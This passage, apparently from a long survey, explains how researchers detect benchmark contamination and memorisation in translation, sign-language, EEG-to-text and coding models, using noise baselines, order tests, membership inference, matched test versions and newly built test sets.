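Hiding the hands removed nearly all the content on the Chinese videos, as expected, but only a third or less on the weather forecasts. The architectures were the same, so the difference presumably comes from the data. Ranum and colleagues suspect the cause is the narrow range of possible content in a weather forecast.

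Another possibility is that the hands and face carry some of the same information. Signers of German Sign Language often mouth the German word while making a sign, so a model may still read the lips when the hands are masked, and vice versa. Masking both is therefore better evidence, and it cut the question-answering scores on the weather forecasts to between 16% and 35% of their original level. Even then, the arms remained visible, and the masks followed the outline of the hands closely enough to reveal some handshapes. Covering the hands and face with solid boxes instead lowered the scores by about ten more percentage points. So the researchers are not quite right to describe the 7.3 points as what the models score without reading any signing.

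Noise lowered every model to 1.2 BLEU points or less. The models must therefore have used something in the videos, since one that ignored its input would have kept its score. (For five models, the researchers replaced the encoded video with noise, and for the sixth they replaced the pixels, so the conditions were not identical.)

On the weather forecasts, models given noise still produced 69% as many of the reference's function words, such as articles and prepositions, as they had with the real video. For content words, the figure across the two datasets was only 7% to 16%. Function words accounted for 37% of the original BLEU scores, or about 8 points on the weather forecasts, although many of them have no separate sign. A system could therefore raise its BLEU score by producing more typical German without interpreting the signing any better.

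### Scores against similarity to the training data

The repetitive language of weather forecasts also means that many test references resemble training sentences. Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026), in *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*, introduced a measure of this, on which Ranum and colleagues later built. The training-likeness of a sentence s is its similarity to the closest target sentence t in the training data:

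training-likeness(s) = maximum over t of similarity(s, t)

The similarity is a character-level score from 0 to 100, where 100 means an exact copy. One test reference forecasts a light to moderate wind that will be stronger by the sea. The closest training sentence scores 91.4 because it differs only in using "see" instead of "meer" for the sea and in the grammatical changes this requires. Two sentences about pleasant weather in the west or southwest, with different times and regions, score 74.3.

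The average was 78.2 for the weather forecasts and 46.7 for CSL-Daily, though Alkain and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages. They divided the weather dataset's test sentences into quarters by how closely they resembled the training data and calculated BLEU for each quarter. Unlike GFSLT-VLP, TwoStream-SLT uses glosses.

| Model | Least training-like quarter | Second | Third | Most training-like quarter |
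|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 4.6 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 56.0 |
| TwoStream-SLT | 10.3 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 62.5 |

About 5% of the references occurred verbatim in the training data. Alkain and colleagues do not call this strict contamination, because only the written sentences recurred, not the videos. Sentences similar to the training data are often greetings and other formulas, which may be easier to translate even for a model that has never seen them. The quarter most similar to the training data also had the shortest sentences. As with the Egyptian formulas, the rise in BLEU therefore reflects both exposure and a difference in difficulty.

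The outputs give better evidence of memorisation. GFSLT-VLP produced an exact copy of a training sentence for 16% of the weather videos, about three times the share of references that matched a training sentence exactly. It often did so when the reference resembled nothing in the training data. On LSE-Health, a Spanish Sign Language dataset on health, more than a quarter of its outputs were exact copies, and its BLEU score was only 4.3. Copying on that scale is clearly memorisation, but it did little to raise the score because the model usually copied the wrong sentence.

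Ranum and colleagues tried to separate training-likeness from sentence length. They moved a window 12 points wide along the training-likeness scale and, within each window, fitted a regression of the sentence scores on both training-likeness and length. They then expressed the coefficient β for training-likeness as a percentage of the model's average score:

sensitivity = 100 × β ÷ average score

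A sensitivity of 10 means that, among sentences of the same length, one more point of training-likeness is associated with a score increase of 10% of the model's average. Dividing by the average makes BLEU comparable with the question-answering score, which is much higher.

On the weather forecasts, BLEU's sensitivity was 3.9% over most of the range below a training-likeness of 80, then climbed to 32% for the most training-like sentences. The question-answering score's sensitivity rose only from 2.4% to 6.5%. One would expect a steep rise close to an exact match if the models had stored whole sentences. However, the regression does not control for how formulaic a sentence is, and more training-like sentences are probably more formulaic.

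The regression left out the 31 references found verbatim in the training data, because they all have the same training-likeness and no slope can be fitted to them. They were also less than half as long as the sentences with the next-highest training-likeness. The models averaged 52.5 BLEU on these 31 sentences and 21.4 on the rest, with question-answering scores of 79.7 and 57.1. The models therefore conveyed more of the content of the 31 sentences as well as more of the wording, so some of the advantage on them may be genuine. Retraining the models without these sentences would show how much.

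Ranum and colleagues also scored the tenth of the weather test that was least training-like. BLEU there was only 12% of its value on the full test, while the question-answering score was 57% of its value. The gap looks like strong evidence that memorised wording supports BLEU, but this comparison had no control for length, and BLEU would fall faster anyway because of how it works. Suppose each word of the output is right with probability q, independently of the others. The four precisions are then about q, q², q³ and q⁴, and with no brevity penalty:

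BLEU ≈ 100 × (q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = 100 × q^2.5

Halving q, the share of correct words, from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers BLEU from 57 to 10, a fall of 82%. By the same rule, if the share of correct words fell to 57% of its original value, BLEU would fall to about 24% of its original value. This is only a rough guide because the question-answering score does not measure correct words, but it suggests that the form of the metric accounts for much of the difference between 57% and 12%.

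### Noise in place of brain signals

Researchers have tested the effect of replacing the whole source with noise in work on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Several groups had trained models to turn recordings of people reading into the text they were reading. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) retrained a leading model on random numbers and compared it with the version trained on real recordings, testing both on real recordings and on noise.

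They also examined the scoring. Earlier work had evaluated models with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words at every step instead of its own. The table shows BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches, for the version built on the language model BART.

| Trained on | Tested on | Using its own previous words | Given the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
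| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The model scored as well on noise as on brain signals, whichever it had trained on. Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words, nearly tripled the scores because those words are often enough to predict the next one. Without teacher forcing, the model produced stock sentences. For a film review that began "It's not a particularly good film", it wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946".

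The results for T5, another language model, are less clear. A version trained on EEG scored 16.64 when tested on EEG and 15.42 when tested on noise, and the difference could be a slight effect of the signal or chance. But *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) later compared eight models on the same data, training and testing each on either EEG or noise, and found no statistically distinguishable differences. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a survey, lists five other papers that may have the same problems and recommends noise baselines for future work.

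Removing teacher forcing did not solve the problem. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GLIM, a newer system designed to work without it. Given pure noise, GLIM still produced fluent sentences in the same few patterns, such as sentences beginning "He was". An older model was worse, producing the same sentence for every input. Yet under standard scoring, that model had the highest BLEU-1 of the three systems compared, at 11.9, followed by the researchers' own system, SemKey, at 9.0 and GLIM at 7.8.

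SemKey's output depends on its input, since it turns to gibberish when noise replaces the EEG. With real EEG, the output was closer to the right reference than to a random one 72% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This is weak evidence that SemKey reads sentences from the EEG. The dataset contains film reviews and Wikipedia text, and SemKey can tell with 84% accuracy which of the two a person was reading. If the two were equally common, a system whose output conveyed only a topic guess of that accuracy would score about 67% on the same test.

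*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a system that decodes key concepts from EEG before a language model writes the sentence. The paper reports that, in control experiments, the gains depended on those concepts.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset in which two people repeatedly imagined saying the same sentences. They measured how closely a model's representation of the EEG matched a representation of the text. The correlation was 9% to 17% with real recordings and 1% to 7% with noise, so the models evidently used the signal.

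In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the test consisted of the last two recordings of each sentence, and the training data could contain earlier recordings of the same sentences. Performance improved as they added more of the test sentences to the training data, then stopped improving once all of them were included and only other sentences were being added. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject matter. The same pattern would appear if the model had learned to recognise particular sentences from a person's brain activity and could not decode any others. Testing only on sentences held out of training altogether would distinguish the two explanations.

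### Guessing is different from recalling a test item

Jo and colleagues suggest that the EEG models may have memorised patterns from their training labels, which is a different problem from contamination. They had split the data so that no test sentence appeared in the training set, and the line about the House of Representatives was not the answer to the test item. The model had learned what sentences in the dataset tend to look like and produced one of that kind.

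Noise tests are good at exposing guessing, since a guess doesn't depend on the source. They can easily miss recall, because a model usually needs a cue to produce a stored target, and noise removes that cue. Raunak and Menezes's translation model needed the words "Why study in Peru?" to produce its stored German sentence. It would presumably have failed on noise, as would a model that had learned to translate. A model that recognises 250 sentences and looks up the answer to each can therefore pass a noise test.

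Replacing a name is better at exposing recall, but a model can sometimes restore the original word by guessing. If a researcher changes the wind direction in a weather forecast, a model may write the old direction just because it is the most common. Researchers can address this by changing details that are hard to guess and giving the same altered sources to a reference model that has not seen the original text. Suppose the model under test restores the original number in 40 of 100 altered sentences, and the reference model does so in 2. Guessing is unlikely to explain the 38 additional cases.

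A new test set of the same kind would expose a model that scores well by recalling test items, because it will lose that advantage on sentences it has not seen. A model that guesses typical weather forecasts will keep much of its score on next month's forecasts from the same broadcaster, because they will contain the same phrases, so the new test set would not reveal the guessing.

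## Testing models whose training data are secret

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot search the data or retrain the model without the test items. They can still send text to the model and study its answers, and sometimes the probabilities it assigns. This evidence may help show whether the model saw the test set in training and whether doing so raised its score. These questions need separate tests because a model can store an answer without using it, as Magar and Schwartz found with BERT, and training on similar questions can raise a score even if the model never saw the test itself.

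### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Most benchmarks are public files that list their examples in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model trained on the file may assign it a higher probability, because it may have learned which example follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this difference in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

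In the simplest version, the researcher joins the examples into one long text and records its log probability under the model, then does the same for many random orders. The p-value is:

p = (shuffled orders more probable than the published one + 1) ÷ (shuffled orders + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffled orders are more probable than the published one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. For a model that wasn't trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so p will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This limit on false alarms holds for any model, and the researcher doesn't need to know how it was trained.

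However, 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01, and the published order has to beat nearly all of them. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into shards, or blocks of neighbouring examples, and shuffled the examples within each one. For shard i they calculated:

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. This version can produce very small p-values with few shuffles, although its guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of shards.

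To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The sharded test missed the three sets that appeared once (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48) but detected all seven that appeared at least ten times (p-values below 10⁻¹⁰). In a further experiment, a set had to appear around four times to be detected.

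They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Over 31 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of contamination.

### Where the order test fails

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. For 14 of MMLU's 57 files, the test flagged at least one of two models that could not have been trained on them. One was trained only on biomedical text, and the other was older than MMLU. Oren and colleagues left those 14 files out.

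*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several for three instruction-tuned models. One was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model that was not trained on it could still assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

Translation benchmarks have the same problem. In WMT and FLORES, neighbouring sentences often come from the same article, so shuffling them makes the text incoherent. A researcher would have to shuffle whole articles instead, and even those might be sorted by date or publisher. Running the shuffling test on a model trained before the benchmark was published would help reveal such patterns.

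The test also misses paraphrases and examples that entered the training data one at a time. This is a serious gap for translation because developers usually shuffle the examples when they fine-tune a model. Bloomz could therefore pass an order test on FLORES despite having trained on it. If the two languages are in separate files, a positive result for the English file shows only that the model was trained on the English text. The researcher also needs the log probabilities of a given text, which some commercial services do not provide.

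### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method checks whether the model gives the text a high average log probability per token. Another method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, because unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability.

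A text may also get a high probability just because it is easy to predict, as with the leaked LibriSpeech sentences. Researchers therefore measure how well a method separates members (texts from the training data) from non-members. They usually use the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. In most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing. One reason is that the models had trained on a huge corpus for very few passes, so any one text had little effect on them. The other is that members and non-members of the training data are not clearly distinct. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026)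 notes that a non-member may share long passages with the training data, and that a lightly edited copy of a test item does not count as a match.

Some earlier methods had seemed to work much better, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) traced this to how researchers built their comparisons. In WikiMIA, a common evaluation set, the members are Wikipedia texts from before the models' training ended and the non-members are about later events. Simple classifiers that used only the text, and no model output, separated the two sets better than the published methods did. The same could happen with WMT, where a model may assign lower probabilities to this year's references than to those from 2023 because this year's news contains new names, whether or not the model has seen the 2023 test.

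Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a stronger method that trains many reference models on similar data. It did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly use it on a commercial model, because they would have to train many comparable models on data like the developer's.

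Pooling the evidence from many texts is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. If members score 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average, the AUC for a single text is only about 0.53. With 1,000 texts in each group, the difference between the averages is 0.1 × √(1000/2), or about 2.2 standard errors, which is significant by the usual standard. But pooling can also make a small difference in topic or style significant, so it requires a closer match between the two groups.

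Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that further training after exposure can also weaken the signals that detectors rely on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated several detection methods on released models that had gone through several stages of training, and the methods succeeded in only 201 of 335 cases. The paper concludes that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

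### Comparing a benchmark with a matched version

A positive result from any of these tests would not show how far the score is off. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead defines contamination by its effect, as a high score that does not carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. This definition covers choosing a version of a model because it does well on the benchmark, as well as having test items in the training data.

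ConStat compares the model's score on a benchmark with its score on a matched version. The matched version may be harder or easier, so ConStat uses other models to correct for this, as Vilar and colleagues did with Google Translate. It ranks the reference models' scores on each version, pairs the scores of equal rank, and fits a smooth curve H through the pairs. The curve predicts a score on the original from a score on the matched version:

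estimated effect = score on the original − H(score on the matched version)

Dekoninck and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 60% on the matched version. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated effect is 35 points. They bootstrap both the questions and the reference models to find out how uncertain the estimate is.

The matched version can be the same questions in new words, new questions of the same type, or a different benchmark for the same skill. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned two models in many ways on half of each benchmark, sometimes using the original questions and sometimes reworded ones. With new questions as the comparison, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models, while the best alternative detected 71%. Its estimates also correlated closely (r² = 0.94) with the true effect, measured as the score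 gap between the contaminated half and the other half.

ConStat estimated that 8 percentage points of Mistral 7B's 39% score on GSM8K did not carry over to new questions. Yet Oren and colleagues' order test had found no sign of the GSM8K file in Mistral 7B (p = 0.51). Both results could be right if the model had trained on scattered or reworded items, or on many similar questions. The new questions, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, might also differ from the originals in ways that affect Mistral 7B more than other models.

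Comparisons with a different benchmark are harder to interpret. The small model Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the gap has more to do with format than with contamination, because GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning while MathQA required a single-token answer.

ConStat also measures inflation only relative to other models, so it misses any gain that all the models share. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed ConStat's results for 47 models on four benchmarks and found that contamination had affected one model more than others in only 3 of 188 cases. This is reassuring about rankings, but we can infer little from it about how much contamination has raised all the scores together.

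### Controls and deliberate leaks

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) developed an audit that needs no reference models. Each public question gets two new versions that keep its numbers and answer. The public-form advantage is the model's accuracy on the public wording minus its average accuracy on the new versions.

A model may do better on the original wording simply because the new versions are clumsier. On HellaSwag, Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals than on paraphrases. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote a set of private questions as negative controls and reworded those too. Since no model could have seen these questions, any advantage for the original wording must come from the rewriting.

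The control questions may not behave exactly like the benchmark, so the audit allows for a further difference of ρ points. If the interval for the public-form advantage runs from L to U, and the interval for the controls from L_c to U_c, the interval for the effect of exposure is:

L − U_c − ρ to U − L_c + ρ

For example, suppose the advantage is between 4 and 12 points, the control gap is between −3 and 3, and ρ is 2. The effect of exposure is then between −1 and 17 points. Because this range includes zero, auditors cannot attribute the public wording's clear advantage to exposure.

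Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a science test, and found no advantage that met their criteria. But when they simulated a true advantage of 10 points, the full procedure detected it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The main reason was that they had only 60 control questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC. With 800 GSM8K questions and 200 controls, the detection rate would rise to 58%.

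They also tested the idea behind the audit by deliberately contaminating four small models. They fine-tuned each model on data that included 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions and used the other 100 for comparison. The table shows how much more accuracy rose on the leaked questions than on the others, averaged over four training runs. The last column shows the part of that gain that an audit based on rewording could detect.

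| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewordings | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain survived rewording, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. For StableLM, the audit would have pointed in the wrong direction. The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the share that survives rewording could be quite different for an accidental leak into a large model. In one run, OLMo's accuracy on the questions that had not leaked fell by 34 points, so much of its apparent gain came from avoiding that drop.

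The ConStat experiments support the general finding. Among the GSM8K models that rewording exposed, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large when the comparison used new questions than when it used reworded ones, so rewording revealed less than half of the effect.

For ARC, Opoku and Banahene reworded the questions but not the answer options. A leak raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 on the new versions. The audit did not detect the leak, because a model that had memorised the text of the correct option could still pick it out. When they reworded the options as well, a gain of about 20 points remained.

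Rewording the source would be a similarly weak check for translation, since Bloomz still produced much of the stored Tamil from new Vietnamese sources. It may be better to keep the source and commission a second, private reference translation. Suppose comparable models score 35 BLEU against the published reference and 33 against the new one, while the audited model scores 50 and 34. The audited model's score drops by 16 points on the new reference, compared with 2 for the other models, which would suggest that it had stored the published wording. This comparison would still understate the effect of memorisation, because a recalled reference is usually a good translation and would raise the score against the new reference too.

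### Reading a model's internal activations

Some developers release a model's parameters but not its training data, which lets outsiders examine its internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. If training text produces a distinctive pattern, a probe might separate a suspect benchmark from text the model wasn't trained on. But the probe will also use any difference in topic, length or style between the two.

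In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to control for these nuisance differences. He recorded activations before the model reached the answer, because later ones could reveal whether the model gets the question right. He then trained a probe at each layer and measured how accuracy changed across layers. From this he subtracted the pattern found when probes separate two groups of unseen items that differ in surface features by about the same amount.

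The method needs a comparison set of unseen items so similar to the benchmark's that nobody could tell from the text alone which set an item belongs to. Braun checks this with a classifier that uses no activations from the suspect model's deeper layers. On WikiMIA, this classifier was right about 86% of the time, so the method gave no verdict. Few benchmarks have a suitable comparison set. GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new questions written to match GSM8K, is nearly one. The surest way to get one is to hold back a random part of the benchmark before publishing the rest.

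Oren and colleagues provide such a twin, because they deliberately contaminated their models with a random part of PIQA and left out the rest. Braun ran four comparisons on models that had seen the inserted items 7 or 50 times. One comparison, on the model with 7 copies, gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for uncertainty in the pattern he had subtracted. The 50 copies should also have left a stronger trace than the 7. The order test detected 50 copies of PIQA with a p-value too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Probing could in principle find leaks that leave no trace of the file's order, but so far it has not detected even heavy contamination.

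### Models that reproduce the answers

Sometimes a model reproduces material from the test. OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives an example. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests, and the reference answer is a human programmer's fix.

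OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the new pattern for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the fix had added when given only a short piece of the description.

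GPT-5 had the reference fix when it wrote its questions, so the questions could have revealed parts of it. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. Some examples are also weaker evidence than others. Claude reproduced a comment and several lines that the fix had removed, but those lines were in the old version of the project, which a model receives as part of the task anyway. The projects are public, so a model may have learned a fix from a later version of the code without training on the benchmark, which would still count as contamination.

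The audit also has some evidence about how exposure affects scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The difficulty was often that the hidden tests required something the description didn't mention. One test needed an "edit_only" parameter, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added it around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are about 6% of the benchmark, but exposure may have raised the score by more or less than that. The model may have solved some of them without recalling such details, and exposure may have helped it with other tasks.

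OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Researchers could prompt translation models in the same way, for example by asking for the reference translation of a numbered sentence in a WMT file without supplying the source. An exact answer would be strong evidence of exposure if the sentence contained names or figures that the model could not have predicted. A failure would be much weaker evidence against exposure, because the model may reproduce the reference only when given the source.

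## Building test sets that the model has not seen

Contamination is hard to measure after the fact, so writing a new test is often easier. But no test item is new in every respect. A news report from this morning still consists of familiar words, and it may quote a politician whose name occurs thousands of times in the training data. The interpretation of a good score therefore depends on what the test's designers held out.

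| What is new in the test | What a good score shows | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The document | The model can translate other texts from the same collection | Stock phrases that recur across documents |
| The person signing or speaking | It copes with a different body or voice | Every sentence |
| The combination of words | It can recombine words it knows | Each word and many short phrases |
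| The date of writing | It can translate text that did not exist when it was trained | Topics, names and quotations |
| The language | It can learn from material in the prompt | The subject matter |

### Keeping related sentences together

The easiest way to build a new test is to split existing data better. Suppose a corpus consists of three sets of council minutes with three sentences each. The table gives the English target for each sentence.

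| Minutes | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The meeting opened at nine. | Ms Okafor presented the budget. | Ms Okafor then took questions. |
| B | The meeting opened at nine. | The bridge on Mill Lane is unsafe. | The council will close the bridge in May. |
| C | The chair welcomed two visitors. | The library needs a new roof. | Members approved the roof repairs. |

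A random split by sentence might pick the first sentence of A, the second of B and the third of C for testing. The sentence from A then has an exact copy in the training data, from B. The sentences from B and C each have a neighbour there that supplies a key word, "bridge" or "roof". A model would get none of this help when translating another council's minutes.

Holding out all of A removes the neighbours from the training data, but B still contains A's opening sentence. A developer can avoid both problems by linking any two examples that come from the same document or have nearly identical sources or targets. The developer then puts each chain of linked examples entirely in the training data or entirely in the test set. Here the opening sentence links A to B, so they must stay together, and C has to be the test set.

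In a formulaic corpus, one stock phrase links every document that contains it, so the links can join all the documents into a single group and leave nothing to hold out. It is then more practical to split by document and delete the shared formulas from one side of the split, as Toutou and colleagues proposed for Egyptian.

A grouped split can remove vocabulary the model needs, such as "roof" in this example, as leaving out a whole cluster of near-copies can. So a fall in the score after regrouping doesn't measure how much of the old score came from memorisation.

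### New signers and new sentences

*SignEval 2026 Challenges Results* (Hasanaath, Mineo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter. It reports on two sign language competition tasks built from the same recordings of Saudi Sign Language. In both, a model receives the positions of 86 points on the signer's body, hands and lips in each frame, and outputs a sequence of glosses.

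The signer-independent task had 19,500 training clips of 12 people and 7,800 test clips of five others. The unseen-sentences task had 20,900 training clips and 550 test clips, and no test sentence occurred in training. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra glosses divided by the length of the reference, so lower is better. The table lists some of the teams that entered both tasks.

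| Team | New signers | Unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | 5.68% | 39.73% |
| LiftSign | 5.70% | 27.35% |
| VIPL SLP | 6.37% | 27.62% |
| El-iitk | 7.14% | 28.28% |
| Hang | 9.41% | 73.23% |
| Organisers' baseline | 20.12% | 80.31% |

The winning error rates were 5.68% on new signers and 27.35% on unseen sentences. TEMPO and LiftSign were nearly tied on the first task but 12 points apart on the second, so their scores on new signers gave almost no indication of which would do better on unseen sentences.

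The reason is probably how the recordings were made. For *Isharah*, Alyami, Luqman and colleagues (2025) asked 18 signers to copy reference videos of about 2,000 sentences. When a signer is held out, the training data therefore still contains other people signing the same sentences. In the smallest version of the dataset, the training, validation and test portions of the signer-independent split each contain 499 distinct gloss sequences, which must be almost the same in all three. A system could do very well by recognising which sentence from its training data a new person is signing. That would be useful in a hospital with a fixed list of questions, but not in conversation.

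The unseen sentences could also be harder in themselves, but the evidence for this is limited. In the original splits of the full dataset, they are slightly shorter than the training sentences, at 4.3 glosses on average compared with 4.7. However, 8 of their 136 different glosses never occur in training, because some signers departed from the script. The 750 test clips also cover only 50 different sentences, so a few difficult ones could shift the result. The organisers could settle this by scoring the systems trained for the signer-independent task, which had these sentences in their training data, on the same 50.

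The older systems that Alyami and colleagues tested had smaller gaps between new signers and unseen sentences. SlowFastSign had an error rate of 27.4% on new signers and 45.5% on unseen sentences, while SMKD had 39.0% and 38.8%. Alyami and colleagues suggest that the more complex models rely on memorised gloss patterns. The results fit that explanation, though SMKD's lack of a gap is due as much to its poor score on new signers as to its better score on unseen sentences.

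The researchers also varied the amount of training data while keeping the same 50 test sentences. SMKD's error rate fell from 68.0% to 48.0% and then 38.8% as the number of different gloss sequences in training rose from 399 to 1,076 and then 2,903. Test difficulty can't explain this improvement. The greater variety of sequences probably helped, although the number of training clips also rose.

Neither task holds out the signer and the sentence together. The unseen-sentences test has 15 clips of each sentence, so most of the signers must also appear in its training data. A model would presumably make more errors on a new signer signing a new sentence than it does on either leaderboard.

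### New combinations of known words

The unseen-sentences task is a recent test of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. The best-known early example is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and outputs the actions WALK WALK. On a random split of about 20,000 commands, the networks were right more than 99% of the time.

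Lake and Baroni then held out particular combinations. In one split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, but used other verbs in every kind of phrase. The best network got 1.2% of the new commands with "jump" right, although it had learned "walk twice" and "run twice". In another split, the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, and the best accuracy was 20.8%.

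Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) introduced the CoGnition test set for English–Chinese translation in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*. They trained models on about 196,000 sentence pairs from simple stories. For the test set, they combined words that were common in the training data into 2,160 phrases that never occurred there, and put each phrase into five different sentences. They checked whether the model translated the phrase correctly, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

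A standard transformer mistranslated the phrase in 28.4% of the sentences, and it mistranslated 62.9% of the phrases in at least one of their five contexts. If errors had been independent across sentences, the second figure would have been about 81%. If errors had depended only on the phrase, it would have been 28.4%. So some phrases were harder than others, but whether the model translated a phrase correctly often depended on the surrounding words.

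A new phrase may also be awkward, and only a comparison of models trained with and without the phrase could separate the two effects. Another problem with SCAN is that its networks were trained only on SCAN, whereas a person who hears "jump" once knows from a lifetime of other verbs that "twice" can follow it.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a large language model break each SCAN command into smaller ones and solve them in order. With 14 examples in the prompt, it got 99.7% of the long commands right. SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have been trained on it. But the same model got only about 16% right with a more ordinary prompt, so simple recall is unlikely to explain the higher score.

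To build a compositional test, researchers also need to know what is in the training data. Li, Yin and colleagues could search 196,000 sentence pairs to confirm that a phrase was missing. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, which probably contains most phrases that can be made from common story words. This is one reason the clearest recent evidence comes from small, closed datasets like the Saudi one.

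### Text written after the model was trained

When a model's training data is secret, the usual solution is to test it on text too recent to be in that data. Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, found signs that Claude 3 Opus had been exposed to FLORES, so they built new tests from BBC news reports. Claude still did well at translating less widely used languages into English, so its ability was real despite the contamination of FLORES.

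WMT and the workshops that preceded it have produced new test sets since 2006. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe collecting news from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and an amateur story published online in April. They used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated text tends to be simpler and can distort scores. Professional agencies then produced new reference translations.

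However, a recently published text may have been written much earlier. The Japanese literary test consists of two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because a digital archive had recently added them. A model could have trained on the Japanese text from another source, although the Chinese reference translations were new.

Professional annotators judged the translations in 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. The human references were in the top group for only six pairs, but for English to Icelandic the human translation beat Gemini by 20 points on a scale of 100. Automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one pair, but the annotators rated it considerably lower. Testing on new text prevents a system from scoring well by repeating stored answers, but a system can still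 get a high automatic score if it has learned what the metric rewards.

The organisers also made the 2025 test harder on purpose. For news, speech and social media, they used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. This selection alone could explain why a system scored lower in 2025 than in 2024.

### Old and new tests on a common yardstick

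The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports scores for late-2026 models on both an old test, FLORES-200, which has been public since 2022, and a new one, the 2026 WMT test. Two language-model judges, TransRubric and GEMBA, scored every system out of 100 using the reference translations. The FLORES columns cover translation between English and 31 other languages, and the first four models used extended reasoning.

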